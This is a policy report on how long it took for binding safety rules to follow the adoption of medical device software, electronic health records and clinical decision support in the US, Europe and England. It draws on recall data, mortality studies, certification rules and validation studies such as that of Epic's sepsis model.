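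The FDA examined the quality problems behind voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989, and attributed about 44 per cent of them to design. According to another FDA account, design problems accounted for 45 to 50 per cent of recalls between 1985 and 1989, which alarmed Congress. A study covering fiscal years 1983 to 1991 traced over 90 per cent of software-related device failures to design errors, usually a failure to validate the software before routine production.

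The software figure, which FDA called "even more striking", is partly a matter of definition. Software does not wear out, and copying it rarely introduces faults, so nearly every software failure is a design failure. The figure is better evidence that the 1978 rules missed the problem than that software developers were unusually careless.

FDA analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them, or 7.7 per cent, to software. In 192 of those, companies had introduced the defect while changing the software after its initial release, which supports the requirement to check changes before release. Recalls leave out faults that nobody noticed, and these figures do not include the number of devices containing software, so they are weak evidence of how often such software failed.

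FDA was slower to address software changes in its premarket rules. Stern reports that the agency did not publish formal guidance until 2017 on when a software change to an existing device requires a new 510(k) submission. That year it also began a pilot programme, Pre-Cert, to test whether it could assess a developer's general practices and then review each product more quickly. It ended the pilot in September 2022 because it found the approach difficult to carry out under its existing legal powers. For example, it could not make participants provide more information than the law already required.

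### How long was the lag?

The harm lag was 12 years, from the first overdose in June 1985 to June 1997, when the design rule took effect. It was 13 years if measured to June 1998, when FDA began to penalise breaches. Counting from April 1986, when Hager showed that software was responsible, shortens each figure by about a year.

The adoption lag is harder to measure because it requires the date when half of hospitals used software-run devices. FDA's study of software recalls starts in fiscal 1983, so such devices were evidently on sale by then. If wide use came in the mid-1980s, which is a guess, the adoption lag was also roughly 12 years.

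Congress gave FDA authority over design about halfway through the 12 years, and FDA spent the rest writing the rule. FDA issued advice during those 12 years, but none of it bound manufacturers. The advice included a technical report on software development and a draft policy on software, both in 1987, and guidance for FDA's own reviewers in 1991.

### IEC 62304, a standard that stayed voluntary

Design controls require companies to validate software but do not explain how to write it. IEC 62304, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2006, fills part of that gap. It covers the development and maintenance of medical software and sorts programs by how badly a failure could hurt someone, with stricter requirements for the more dangerous ones. According to *Navigating The New Era Of Design Controls For SaMDs* (2026), a trade column in Med Device Online, the standard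 specifies which records a developer must produce but not how the developer must work. A team can therefore write software in short cycles, as most now do, if it can trace each requirement to a test.

In the United States the standard is still voluntary, although FDA recognises it and companies can cite it in their submissions. The quality regulation that took effect in February 2026 incorporated a different standard, ISO 13485, and replaced most of FDA's own wording on design with a reference to the corresponding clause of ISO 13485. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) estimated that the change would save about $532 million a year, after costs. The new regulation also lets inspectors read companies' internal audits, which were previously exempt from routine inspection, according to Med Device Online.

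### Cybersecurity, a second lag

Design controls were meant to catch a company's own mistakes. They did not explicitly require protection against deliberate interference, which became a separate problem as manufacturers connected devices to networks. In January 2005, FDA issued guidance on networked devices that contain off-the-shelf software. It held manufacturers responsible for addressing security weaknesses and explained that most software patches would not need a new FDA review. In October 2014, it published recommendations on what security information to include in an application for clearance or approval. Neither document created a new legal duty, although FDA could argue that a dangerously insecure design breached the general quality rules.

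In 2008 a team of American university researchers and doctors showed in a laboratory that they could use radio to read private data from a commercial implantable defibrillator and change its settings. They worked at very short range, with no patient involved. The experiment proved that an attack was possible but did not show that anyone was likely to attempt one.

In August 2017, a security weakness led to a US recall of about 465,000 pacemakers made by Abbott and its predecessor, St. Jude Medical. Patients did not need surgery because a clinic could update the device's software by radio in a few minutes. The update carried a small risk, so doctors had to discuss with each patient whether it was worthwhile. The FDA said it knew of no patients harmed by an attack on these devices.

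Congress made cybersecurity compulsory for medical devices in December 2022, when it added section 524B to the food and drug law. The section covers new applications for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must have a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, provide updates, and give FDA a list of the device's software components. The requirements apply to applications submitted from 29 March 2023, but FDA said that until 1 October 2023 it would generally not turn applications away solely because security information was missing. A device already on the market is covered only when its maker submits a new application, for example to make a significant change.

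The compliance date came about 18 years after the first guidance and about 15 years after the laboratory demonstration. The harm lag is harder to measure, because there seems to be no well-documented case before 2023 of an attacker injuring a patient by tampering with a medical device. The closest cases involve attacks on hospitals. In Alabama, a mother sued a hospital over the death of her baby, who was born during a ransomware attack in 2019. She alleged that the attack had kept fetal heart readings from staff who could have acted on them. The hospital denied responsibility. Even if she was right, the attackers disabled the hospital's network, which section 524B does not regulate.

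On this evidence, the cybersecurity rule came before the first well-documented case of the harm it was meant to prevent, so a binding rule can pass without a disaster. Preparation seems to have helped, as it did with the drug laws. FDA had been asking for new powers for several years, and members of Congress had introduced a bill with similar provisions in spring 2022.

### Europe's rules and the breast implant scandal

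In Europe, no central agency approves medical devices. Manufacturers certify most of the lowest-risk products themselves, and private companies called notified bodies review the rest (Cohen, Minssen and colleagues, *AI and Data as Medical Devices*, 2022). A certificate from one country is valid across the European market.

Europe's first general law on medical devices, a 1993 directive, required makers of devices with programmable electronics to ensure that the electronics were reliable and to limit the danger from a single fault. It became fully mandatory in June 1998, the same month FDA began to enforce its design controls, so Europe and the United States had binding rules on software at about the same time. An amendment that applied from March 2010 required manufacturers to validate medical software, including programs sold on their own. Many of these standalone programs stayed in the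 lowest class, however, so no outsider reviewed them before sale.

The reform that changed this followed a scandal unrelated to software. In March 2010, French authorities found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone it had declared. Several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants. A notified body had certified the company's quality system without detecting the fraud. The European Commission proposed new legislation in 2012, and the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation in April 2017.

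The Regulation raised the risk class of much software. A program that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is now in class IIa or higher, which requires assessment by a notified body. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The Regulation also requires information security in software design, so Europe had a binding rule on device cybersecurity almost two years before section 524B applied.

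As with X-ray machines and colour televisions in 1968, a scandal over one product led to tighter rules for another. The harm lag for European software is hard to define because the PIP scandal led Europe to reopen its device law, but no injury from software appears to have prompted the new software classes.

The Regulation was due to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. It took effect on 26 May 2021, more than 11 years after the PIP discovery. Many older products could stay on sale under their existing certificates or declarations until May 2024. Notified bodies could not process the applications in time, and hospitals risked losing products they needed, so in March 2023 the EU extended the deadline again. The highest-risk devices now have until the end of 2027, and most others, including software that moved up from class I, until the end of 2028.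 To qualify for the extension, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and must not significantly change the product's design or purpose, so improving software can end its extension.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision to reduce the cost and delay of certification. It would remove the fixed five-year limit on certificates and put some devices, including certain software, in a lower risk class. Manufacturers' duties will not change until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt the revision. If they accept the new classes, some programs that the 2017 Regulation moved to a higher class could return to a lower one before their makers had to meet the stricter requirements.

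## Why did electronic health records spread before anyone had to prove them safe?

Faulty health record software can injure a patient much as a faulty medical device can. The FDA could have applied its device rules to this software but chose not to. Congress then paid hospitals to install it and later removed most of it from the legal definition of a device. The rules that did bind developers came mostly from conditions attached to that money, and none required proof of safety before hospitals used a product.

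### How Congress paid for adoption

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act became law in February 2009 as part of President Obama's economic stimulus. From 2011, doctors and hospitals that made "meaningful use" of certified record software received extra money from Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A doctor could collect up to $44,000 from Medicare over five years or $63,750 from Medicaid over six. A hospital's payment started at a base of $2 million and rose with the number of patients it discharged. From 2015, Medicare paid less to those who had not complied. The subsidies came to more than $30 billion, according to KFF Health News' *No Safety Switch*, an investigation with *Fortune* magazine.

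To qualify in the first stage, a hospital had to show, among other things, that doctors had used a computer to enter at least one drug order for more than 30 per cent of patients on medication. These conditions measured how much staff used the software but not whether it harmed anyone.

The share of non-federal hospitals with electronic records rose from 9.4 per cent in 2008 to 83.8 per cent in 2015, according to a national hospital survey cited in *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* (Kharrazi, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018). The survey counted a hospital if at least one of its clinical units had a basic system. The share passed half in 2013, rising from 44.4 per cent in 2012 to 59.4 per cent. The paper's own data come from an industry survey that ranks hospitals by what their software can do. About 38 per cent had reached the stage that includes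 ordering by computer in 2012, and about 68 per cent had by 2014, which also puts wide use at about 2013.

The HITECH subsidies seem to explain most of the acceleration in adoption. *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains In Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compares general hospitals, which could receive the money, with psychiatric, rehabilitation and other hospitals that could not. Annual growth in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points in the eligible group and from 0.1 to 3.3 in the other, though the two kinds of hospital differ in other ways. Kharrazi and colleagues also give the subsidies some of the credit, because their statistical model found that outside pressure drove the early stages of adoption more than hospitals' own motives did. That evidence is weaker, because most of those stages had peaked by 2007, two years before HITECH.

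### What the early studies of computerised ordering found

Researchers had published conflicting evidence on safety before Congress approved the funding. Much of this evidence concerned computerised ordering, in which a doctor types an order for a drug or test instead of writing it on paper. Nobody has to decipher handwriting, and the software can warn about allergies and dangerous drug combinations.

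Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, studied a large teaching hospital that had used a computerized ordering system for years. They surveyed 261 junior doctors, held focus groups, and interviewed and observed staff. They identified 22 ways in which the system made medication errors more likely. For example, the screen listed drugs in the sizes the pharmacy stocked, so a doctor who saw 10-milligram tablets could mistake 10 milligrams for a normal dose when the effective dose was two or three times higher. A patient's drugs could also be spread over many screens, so a doctor might miss one. About three-quarters of the doctors had encountered several of these risks, often weekly or more. The study did not count injuries or compare the system with paper, so it shows that computers create new kinds of error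 but not whether they cause more errors overall.

Three studies of children's hospitals did count deaths.

| Hospital | Patients | Period | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 13 months before, 5 months after | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle | About 2,500 admissions to intensive care | 13 months before, 13 months after | 4.22% | 3.46% |
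| Stanford | About 97,000 discharges from the whole hospital | Almost 7 years before, 18 months after | 1.01 per 100 discharges | 0.72 per 100 discharges |

The Pittsburgh study, *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005), found that the odds of death were about 3.3 times as high with the new system, after adjustment for other risk factors. The doctors had a plausible explanation. Previously, they could order drugs while a sick child was still on the way. With the new system, they had to wait until the child had arrived and a clerk had registered the admission. An order that took seconds on paper also took a minute or two on screen, which kept a doctor away from the bedside. But the hospital had moved its intensive care drugs to a central pharmacy at the same time, and the five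 months after the change were mostly winter, so the software was probably not the only cause.

Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) reported in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* that the fall in deaths at the Seattle hospital, which had installed a product from the same company, was too small to distinguish from chance. Seattle had prepared standard sets of orders for intensive care before the switch, so doctors did not have to build each order from scratch. Longhurst, Parast and colleagues (2010) reported in *Decrease in Hospital-wide Mortality Rate After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* that deaths at Stanford fell by 20 per cent after adjustment. The margin of error ran from about 1 to 40 per cent, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other improvements in care as the reason fewer children died.

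Together, the three studies suggest that a hospital's preparation matters at least as much as the product. This complicated the case for regulation, because a federal test of the software alone might have passed the product that Pittsburgh and Seattle both bought and missed the problems in Pittsburgh.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) uses results from a test that 2,314 hospitals took at least once. Hospital staff entered orders for invented patients, modelled on orders that had injured or killed real ones, and recorded whether the software warned them. The average hospital's system caught 53.9 per cent of the dangerous orders in 2009 and 65.6 per cent in 2018, so about a third still went through without a warning after nine years and tens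 of billions of dollars of spending. By 2018 the systems caught 85.6 per cent of dangerous orders on simple checks such as allergies, but only 46.1 per cent on checks that depend on a patient's diagnosis or laboratory results. The choice of software company explained only about a tenth of the variation between hospitals. A missed warning does not always lead to injury, since a pharmacist or nurse may catch the order.

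### Why FDA stayed out

Since the mid-1980s, the FDA had treated health record software as low risk because a doctor or other "learned intermediary" stood between the computer and the patient. Device makers had to report injuries, but under this policy most health record companies did not. At least one, Cerner, concluded its products were devices and sent in some reports anyway.

The size of the HITECH programme led some FDA staff to question the policy. In September 2009 they put their case to Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, who agreed that the agency needed to be involved. In February 2010 Jeffrey Shuren, who ran FDA's device centre, testified that in two years FDA had received 260 reports of malfunctions that could have harmed patients. The agency had linked the malfunctions to six deaths and 44 injuries. Shuren said the reports were probably the "tip of the iceberg" and set out three options.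 The mildest was to make companies register their products and report dangerous incidents.

David Blumenthal, who ran the subsidy programme as head of ONC, called the reports "anecdotal". In a sense they were, because nobody knew how many patients had been treated safely with the software or how many injuries had gone unreported. Mandatory reporting was the obvious way to find out, but ONC would then have had to publicise the dangers of software it was supposed to get hospitals to adopt. Dean Sittig, who researches the safety of these systems, told KFF Health News that ONC was "trying to promote" them and had little interest in what could go wrong.

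Some safety advocates also feared that if the FDA had to approve every software update, hospitals would wait longer for urgent repairs. Companies argued that regulation would discourage innovation, and that qualifying for the subsidies already required them to build many features, such as a box to show that a doctor had asked about smoking.

### What became of the proposals

In March 2010 an ONC working group suggested that doctors and hospitals report hazards to a national database or lose their subsidies, but the idea never got past the drafting stage. It would have been an enforceable safety rule, and cheap to police because the government was already checking subsidy claims.

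ONC asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government, to study the problem. The institute's *Health IT and Patient Safety*, published in November 2011, recommended that companies be required to report deaths, injuries and near misses, and that users report them voluntarily. It also recommended that an independent federal body investigate accidents and publish its findings, as happens in aviation. Under its proposals, the health secretary would review progress every year and tell FDA to regulate the software if progress was insufficient. One member, Richard Cook, dissented because he wanted FDA to regulate the products as medical devices immediately. He wrote that nobody knew the extent of the injuries because nobody had looked for them systematically.

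In 2012 Congress told FDA, ONC and the Federal Communications Commission to propose a risk-based strategy for health IT. Their *FDASIA Health IT Report*, published in April 2014, sorted software by its function, regardless of the machine it ran on. Under its proposal, administrative functions such as billing would need no extra oversight, and FDA would continue to regulate functions typical of devices, such as the analysis of medical images. "Health management" functions, including drug ordering and most decision support, fell in between. The report proposed that industry standards, certification and a new safety centre take the place of FDA regulation for these functions, even where they met the legal definition of a device.

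The safety centre would have collected and analysed reports of harm but had no power to punish. ONC asked for $5 million to run it. In June 2014 four senior House Republicans questioned whether ONC had the legal authority to create it, and one of them, Marsha Blackburn, complained of regulatory "mission creep". A Congressional Research Service report in early 2015 seemed to support them. ONC then asked Congress for the authority and the money, but Congress granted neither. The agencies had offered the centre as part of the reason for FDA to hold back from regulating, and FDA still held back when the centre was not created.

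### The Cures Act

Under the 21st Century Cures Act, which President Obama signed on 13 December 2016, electronic health records are not devices if they meet three conditions. Health professionals, or people they supervise, must create, store, transfer or review the records. The software must be certified under ONC's programme. The software function must not interpret or analyse the records to diagnose or treat a patient. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KFF Health News suggests when it reports that the Act "states flatly" that electronic health records are not devices. The same section of the Act sets a separate test for decision support.

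FDA can bring a record function back under device law if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must first publish a proposed order, explain its reasons and take comments. FDA would need evidence of harm to make that finding, but record companies have no general duty to send it that evidence.

In practice, the Act changed less than it appears to, because FDA had not enforced device law against this software for about 30 years. But until 2016, the agency could have started enforcing it after a serious accident just by changing its own policy.

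Jacob Reider, a former interim head of ONC, told KFF Health News that officials used to ask each other what the equivalent of a plane crash would be. Record software has had no single disaster like the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings. Its errors happen one patient at a time in thousands of hospitals. A California woman lost most of her left leg because the software had filed another patient's cancer report in her record.

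In *Identifying Electronic Health Record Usability and Safety Challenges in Pediatric Settings*, Ratwani, Savage and colleagues (2018) reviewed 9,000 reports of medication problems from three institutions that treat children, choosing reports that probably involved the software. The software's design had contributed to 3,243 of the problems, and 609 of those might have harmed the child, though none would have made front-page news on its own.

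### Usability tests, the first binding safety rule

In September 2012 ONC published the 2014 Edition of its certification criteria. One criterion, "safety-enhanced design", applied to eight functions in which mistakes are especially dangerous, including drug ordering, allergy lists and electronic prescribing. A developer had to follow a recognised method of designing for users, then watch people perform set tasks, such as changing a dose, with the finished product. It had to record how often they failed, what errors they made and how long they took. ONC made the results public. Another criterion required developers to state which quality management system, if any, they had used to build and maintain the software.

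This was an enforceable safety rule because Medicare money depended on certification. Certified software now supports care at more than 96 per cent of hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

But the rule had no pass mark, so a developer that ran the tests and reported the results could be certified however bad they were. Certification bodies also did not apply the rule strictly. Ratwani, Benda and colleagues (2015) examined the reports of 41 large certified developers in *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards*. Fourteen had not stated their design method, which the criterion required, and 26 had tested fewer than the 15 participants that federal guidance recommended. ONC later set a minimum of 10 participants.

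The tests also took place before hospitals adapted the software to their own needs. *A usability and safety analysis of electronic health records* (Ratwani, Savage and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which emergency doctors at four hospitals, two for each of the two largest suppliers, performed the same tasks. The error rate for prescribing a steroid in gradually falling doses ranged from 17 to 50 per cent across the hospitals.

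In October 2016 ONC expanded its own authority so that it could directly review certified software that posed a serious risk to public health or safety, and suspend or withdraw its certificate.

The adoption lag was about one year, since adoption among hospitals passed 50% in 2013 and they were due to use 2014 Edition software from 2014, though Medicare let hospitals with late upgrades use older versions that year. The lag was arguably minus two years, because the first certification criteria, in force for the 2011 payments, already required software to warn about drug interactions. The harm lag was nine years measured from the 2005 Pittsburgh study, or four measured from FDA's 2010 count.

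These lags are short partly because the subsidies brought wide use and certification at almost the same time. They also depend on counting a usability test as a safety rule. No American rule has ever required a vendor of electronic health records to show that its product is safe before selling it, so the lag for that requirement is already more than 13 years and still growing.

### eClinicalWorks and the False Claims Act

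The largest penalty came under the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era fraud law that punishes anyone who causes the government to pay a false claim. The law lets a private whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. Doctors had to use certified software to collect their subsidies, so a developer that cheated on certification could make thousands of its customers' claims false.

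Brendan Delaney, who had worked on installing eClinicalWorks software for New York City, brought such a case. The Department of Justice joined it and announced a $155 million settlement in May 2017. The government alleged that the company had prepared its software for the test by typing in only the 16 drug codes that the test used, although the software was supposed to be able to retrieve any drug code from a standard database. The government also alleged that the software did not always record orders for scans correctly or check reliably for drug interactions. The company denied wrongdoing.

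The settlement imposed safety duties that were not in any general rule. For five years eClinicalWorks had to pay an independent organisation to monitor its software quality and tell customers promptly about problems that could endanger patients. In 2018 the health department's inspector general fined it $132,500 for reporting some of those problems late. Two other developers, Greenway Health and NextGen, later settled similar claims for $57 million and $31 million.

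The Act strongly deters developers from lying in certification, but it protects public money, and a developer that honestly reports a poor usability test has made no false statement. It also depends on a whistleblower who understands the software well enough to notice the fraud.

### Information blocking and the SAFER guides

The Cures Act also banned information blocking, or unreasonably interfering with access to, or exchange of, patients' electronic records. Like privacy law, the ban is a borderline safety rule. A missing record can lead to the wrong treatment, but Congress was mainly concerned with competition and patients' access to their own data. The Act also restricted contract terms that kept customers from discussing software faults.

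The ban shows how long a statute can take to acquire a penalty:

- Congress passed it in December 2016, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for developers.
- ONC's rule defining the exceptions appeared in May 2020, and regulated parties had to comply from April 2021, after a delay for the pandemic.
- The inspector general could impose the fines on developers only from September 2023.
- Hospitals faced reduced Medicare payments for violations from July 2024.

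So a developer could break the law for almost two and a half years after the compliance date without risking a fine. When the health department promised tougher enforcement in September 2025, it had not yet announced any fines.

Hospitals must also assess themselves against the SAFER guides, checklists of recommended practices that ONC first published in 2014 for voluntary use. The guides cover matters such as what staff should do when the system fails and how to avoid opening the wrong patient's record. In 2022 Medicare began asking hospitals whether they had done the assessment, but accepted "no" as an answer. Since 2024 a hospital has had to answer "yes" or lose part of its annual payment increase. It does not have to fix any problems it finds. Even so, the requirement is one of the few American rules on how a hospital sets up and runs its software, where the ordering studies found much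 of the danger.

### The October 2026 certification rule

In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists safety-enhanced design and quality management among those to be removed. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC argued that the design practices behind the usability criterion were already widespread, that few people used the published results, and that the administrative cost was no longer justified. It is plausible that few people used the results, since hospitals rarely change supplier over a test report. It is harder to accept that the design practices were widespread, given the finding that a third of large developers had not named their design method.

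ONC issued the final rule, HTI-5, in October 2026. It removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It also drops the requirement to show users the source attributes of predictive tools. ONC had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria too, but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, notes that small and rural providers were the most worried because they had the least power to demand security features in their contracts.

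Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule also kept "usability and quality management baselines". Gayed, who writes for investors and relies on Pennic's article, adds that developers will attest to safety-enhanced design instead of submitting laboratory tests with users. If Gayed is right, the rule keeps the safety-enhanced design criterion but drops the testing that produced public evidence. A developer that attests falsely could still be sued under the False Claims Act, as eClinicalWorks was, but outsiders would have fewer test results to help them detect the false claim.

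GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, and some amendments take effect on 1 January 2027. The existing criteria apply until then.

### England's safety cases

England took a different approach around the time of the HITECH Act. In 2009 the National Health Service (NHS) issued two standards on clinical risk, now called DCB0129 and DCB0160. The first applies to companies that make health software, and the second to the hospitals and other organisations that deploy it.

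Both standards require a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer's team lists the ways the software could hurt a patient, estimates how likely and serious each is, and records what will reduce the risk. The manufacturer then writes a safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use. The hospital writes its own safety case before switching the system on, taking into account its staff, other software and way of working. The manufacturer and hospital must update their documents when something important changes.

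This comes much closer to requiring proof of safety than American certification does. The hospital's safety case also covers the stage at which the problems in Pittsburgh arose. A team that asked what would happen to a critically ill child who had not yet been registered might well have found the problem in advance.

The NHS also collected reports of harm, as the American safety centre would have done. *Clinical safety of England's national programme for IT* (Magrabi, Baker and colleagues, 2015) analysed all 850 safety events reported to the programme between 2005 and 2011. Twenty-two had harmed patients, three of whom died. Most of the rest were hazards that staff had noticed before anyone was hurt. These numbers cannot be used to compare the safety of English and American software, because the two countries collected reports so differently.

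England's weakness is enforcement. No regulator approves the safety cases before a system goes live, and the Health and Social Care Act 2012 required NHS bodies only to "have regard" to standards of this kind. Suppliers had to comply mainly because NHS contracts required it. Parliament legislated in 2022 to turn "have regard" into a duty to comply, and in 2025 to extend such standards to software suppliers directly. English developers had to make a full argument for safety but faced little direct penalty if the argument was poor, whereas an American developer that skipped a usability test could cause its customers to lose Medicare money.

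## Did clinical decision support ever come under binding safety rules?

Clinical decision support ranges from a warning that two drugs interact to a program that estimates a patient's chance of dying. Certified health record software has had to check for drug interactions since 2011. Predictive tools had no federal safety rule of their own until January 2025, when developers of certified software had to start disclosing how they built and tested these tools. That requirement ends on 28 December 2026. Device law could have covered predictive tools much earlier, but for almost 40 years the FDA has mostly not regulated decision support if a clinician could check the computer's advice.

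### From "competent human intervention" to the Cures Act

FDA published a draft policy on computer products in September 1987 and revised it in 1989. A program that helped doctors make decisions would not have to meet most device requirements if it allowed "competent human intervention" before it could affect the patient. A doctor who disagreed with a suggested diagnosis, for instance, could ignore it. Patients treated with the Therac-25 had no such protection, because its software controlled the radiation beam directly.

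FDA never finalised the draft and withdrew it in 2005, explaining that medical software had become too varied and complex for one general policy. It issued no replacement specific to decision support. For the next 11 years, developers had little guidance beyond the legal definition of a device and FDA's habit of not enforcing it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 then made a version of the 1987 idea law.

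### The Cures Act's four-part test

Under the Act, a decision support function is not a device if it meets four conditions, which the law firm Covington sets out in a client note:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from a diagnostic test, or patterns from equipment that records the body's signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
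4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

A medical program that fails any of the four criteria is still a device, and its maker must follow device law. The table shows how the test applies to a drug-interaction alert and to a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours.

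| Condition | Drug-interaction alert | Sepsis predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met: it reads a list of prescriptions | Met if it uses occasional readings of pulse and temperature, but not if it analyses a continuous feed from a monitor |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Met | Not met, in FDA's view, because it gives an urgent warning about one specific disease |
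| 4. Basis open to review | Met: it names both drugs and cites the official labelling | Not met, in FDA's view, if the formula is secret or the doctor has no time to check it |
| Result | Not a device | A device, in FDA's view |

The drug alert would become a device if its developer intended it for patients, because the third condition covers only software for professionals. The fourth condition depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a program can meet it even if doctors accept every recommendation without looking at the reasons.

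As with health records, FDA can issue an order bringing an exempt function back under device law if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely.

### FDA's changing guidance

In its first draft guidance on the test, in December 2017, FDA interpreted the fourth condition strictly. A doctor had to be able to reach the same recommendation without the software, using public sources. FDA also proposed not to enforce device law against some simple tools for patients, even though the Act does not exempt them. In a second draft, in September 2019, FDA used a risk scale from an international group of regulators and proposed not to enforce device law against some software with hidden reasoning if it dealt only with minor conditions.

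The final version of September 2022 was much stricter. FDA dropped the risk scale and the lenient treatment of tools for patients. It also read the plural "recommendations" in the Act to mean that a program had to offer the doctor a list of options. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that a single specific output or a risk score for a particular disease made a program a device. Software for urgent decisions also counted as a device, partly because people tend to accept what a computer proposes (automation bias). FDA listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device.

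Critics argued that FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote. Their objection to requiring more than one recommendation was strong, since sometimes only one drug suits a patient and a developer would have had to pad the list. Their objection to the treatment of urgent decisions was weaker, because the fourth condition concerns independent review, which a doctor with two minutes to act can hardly carry out.

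FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies, call that unusual for changes of this size. FDA still considers that a program giving one specific recommendation fails the third condition, but it now exercises enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Covington notes that FDA does not define how a developer should judge whether only one option is clinically appropriate.

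FDA also will not enforce device law against some risk scores, such as a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Such a program does need FDA review if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or relies on genetic data with no established relevance. FDA gives no cut-off between 24 hours and the indefinite future. A sepsis predictor, which typically warns hours ahead, seems to need review under both the 2022 and the 2026 versions.

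FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, but the document does not mention AI. FDA addressed generative AI in a separate paper in 2026.

These documents are guidance and bind no one, so the maker of a heart-risk score had the same legal obligations before and after the 2026 change. The change affected how likely FDA was to act, and Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA could withdraw its leniency. If FDA tried to enforce its reading of the Act, a developer could challenge that reading in court, and since *Loper Bright* the judge would not defer to the agency.

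### Failures that clinicians could not easily see

Predictive tools spread while FDA was working on its guidance. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) reports that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive models within their record software in 2024, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. Two-thirds of clinicians now use AI in their work, including for many tasks other than prediction, according to an American Medical Association figure cited in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026).

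Hospitals often rely on the supplier's word that a model works. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2023 survey, 79 per cent of hospitals with predictive models got them from their record software company. Only 61 per cent had tested their models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44 per cent had tested them for bias.

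Hundreds of hospitals used a model from Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software. It calculated a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared its scores with the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

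The researchers calculated the model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63 at Michigan.

At the alert threshold used in the study, the model caught a third of sepsis cases and missed 1,709. It would have raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays, and only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert would have been most useful.

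The study showed that a hospital could not assume the supplier's accuracy figures were correct, and most hospitals have fewer researchers than Michigan to check them. But it covered a single hospital system, and Epic objected that hospitals were meant to adjust the model to their own patients. The study also did not count injuries, and doctors at Michigan recognised many of the cases the model missed. Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

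In April 2024 the FDA showed that it could review such tools by authorising a sepsis predictor from the company Prenosis. By then, hospitals had used Epic's sepsis model for years without FDA review.

A different flaw, racial bias, affected software that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as more nursing time and earlier appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for this help, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those selected, but would have made up 46.5 per cent if equally sick people had had an equal chance of help.

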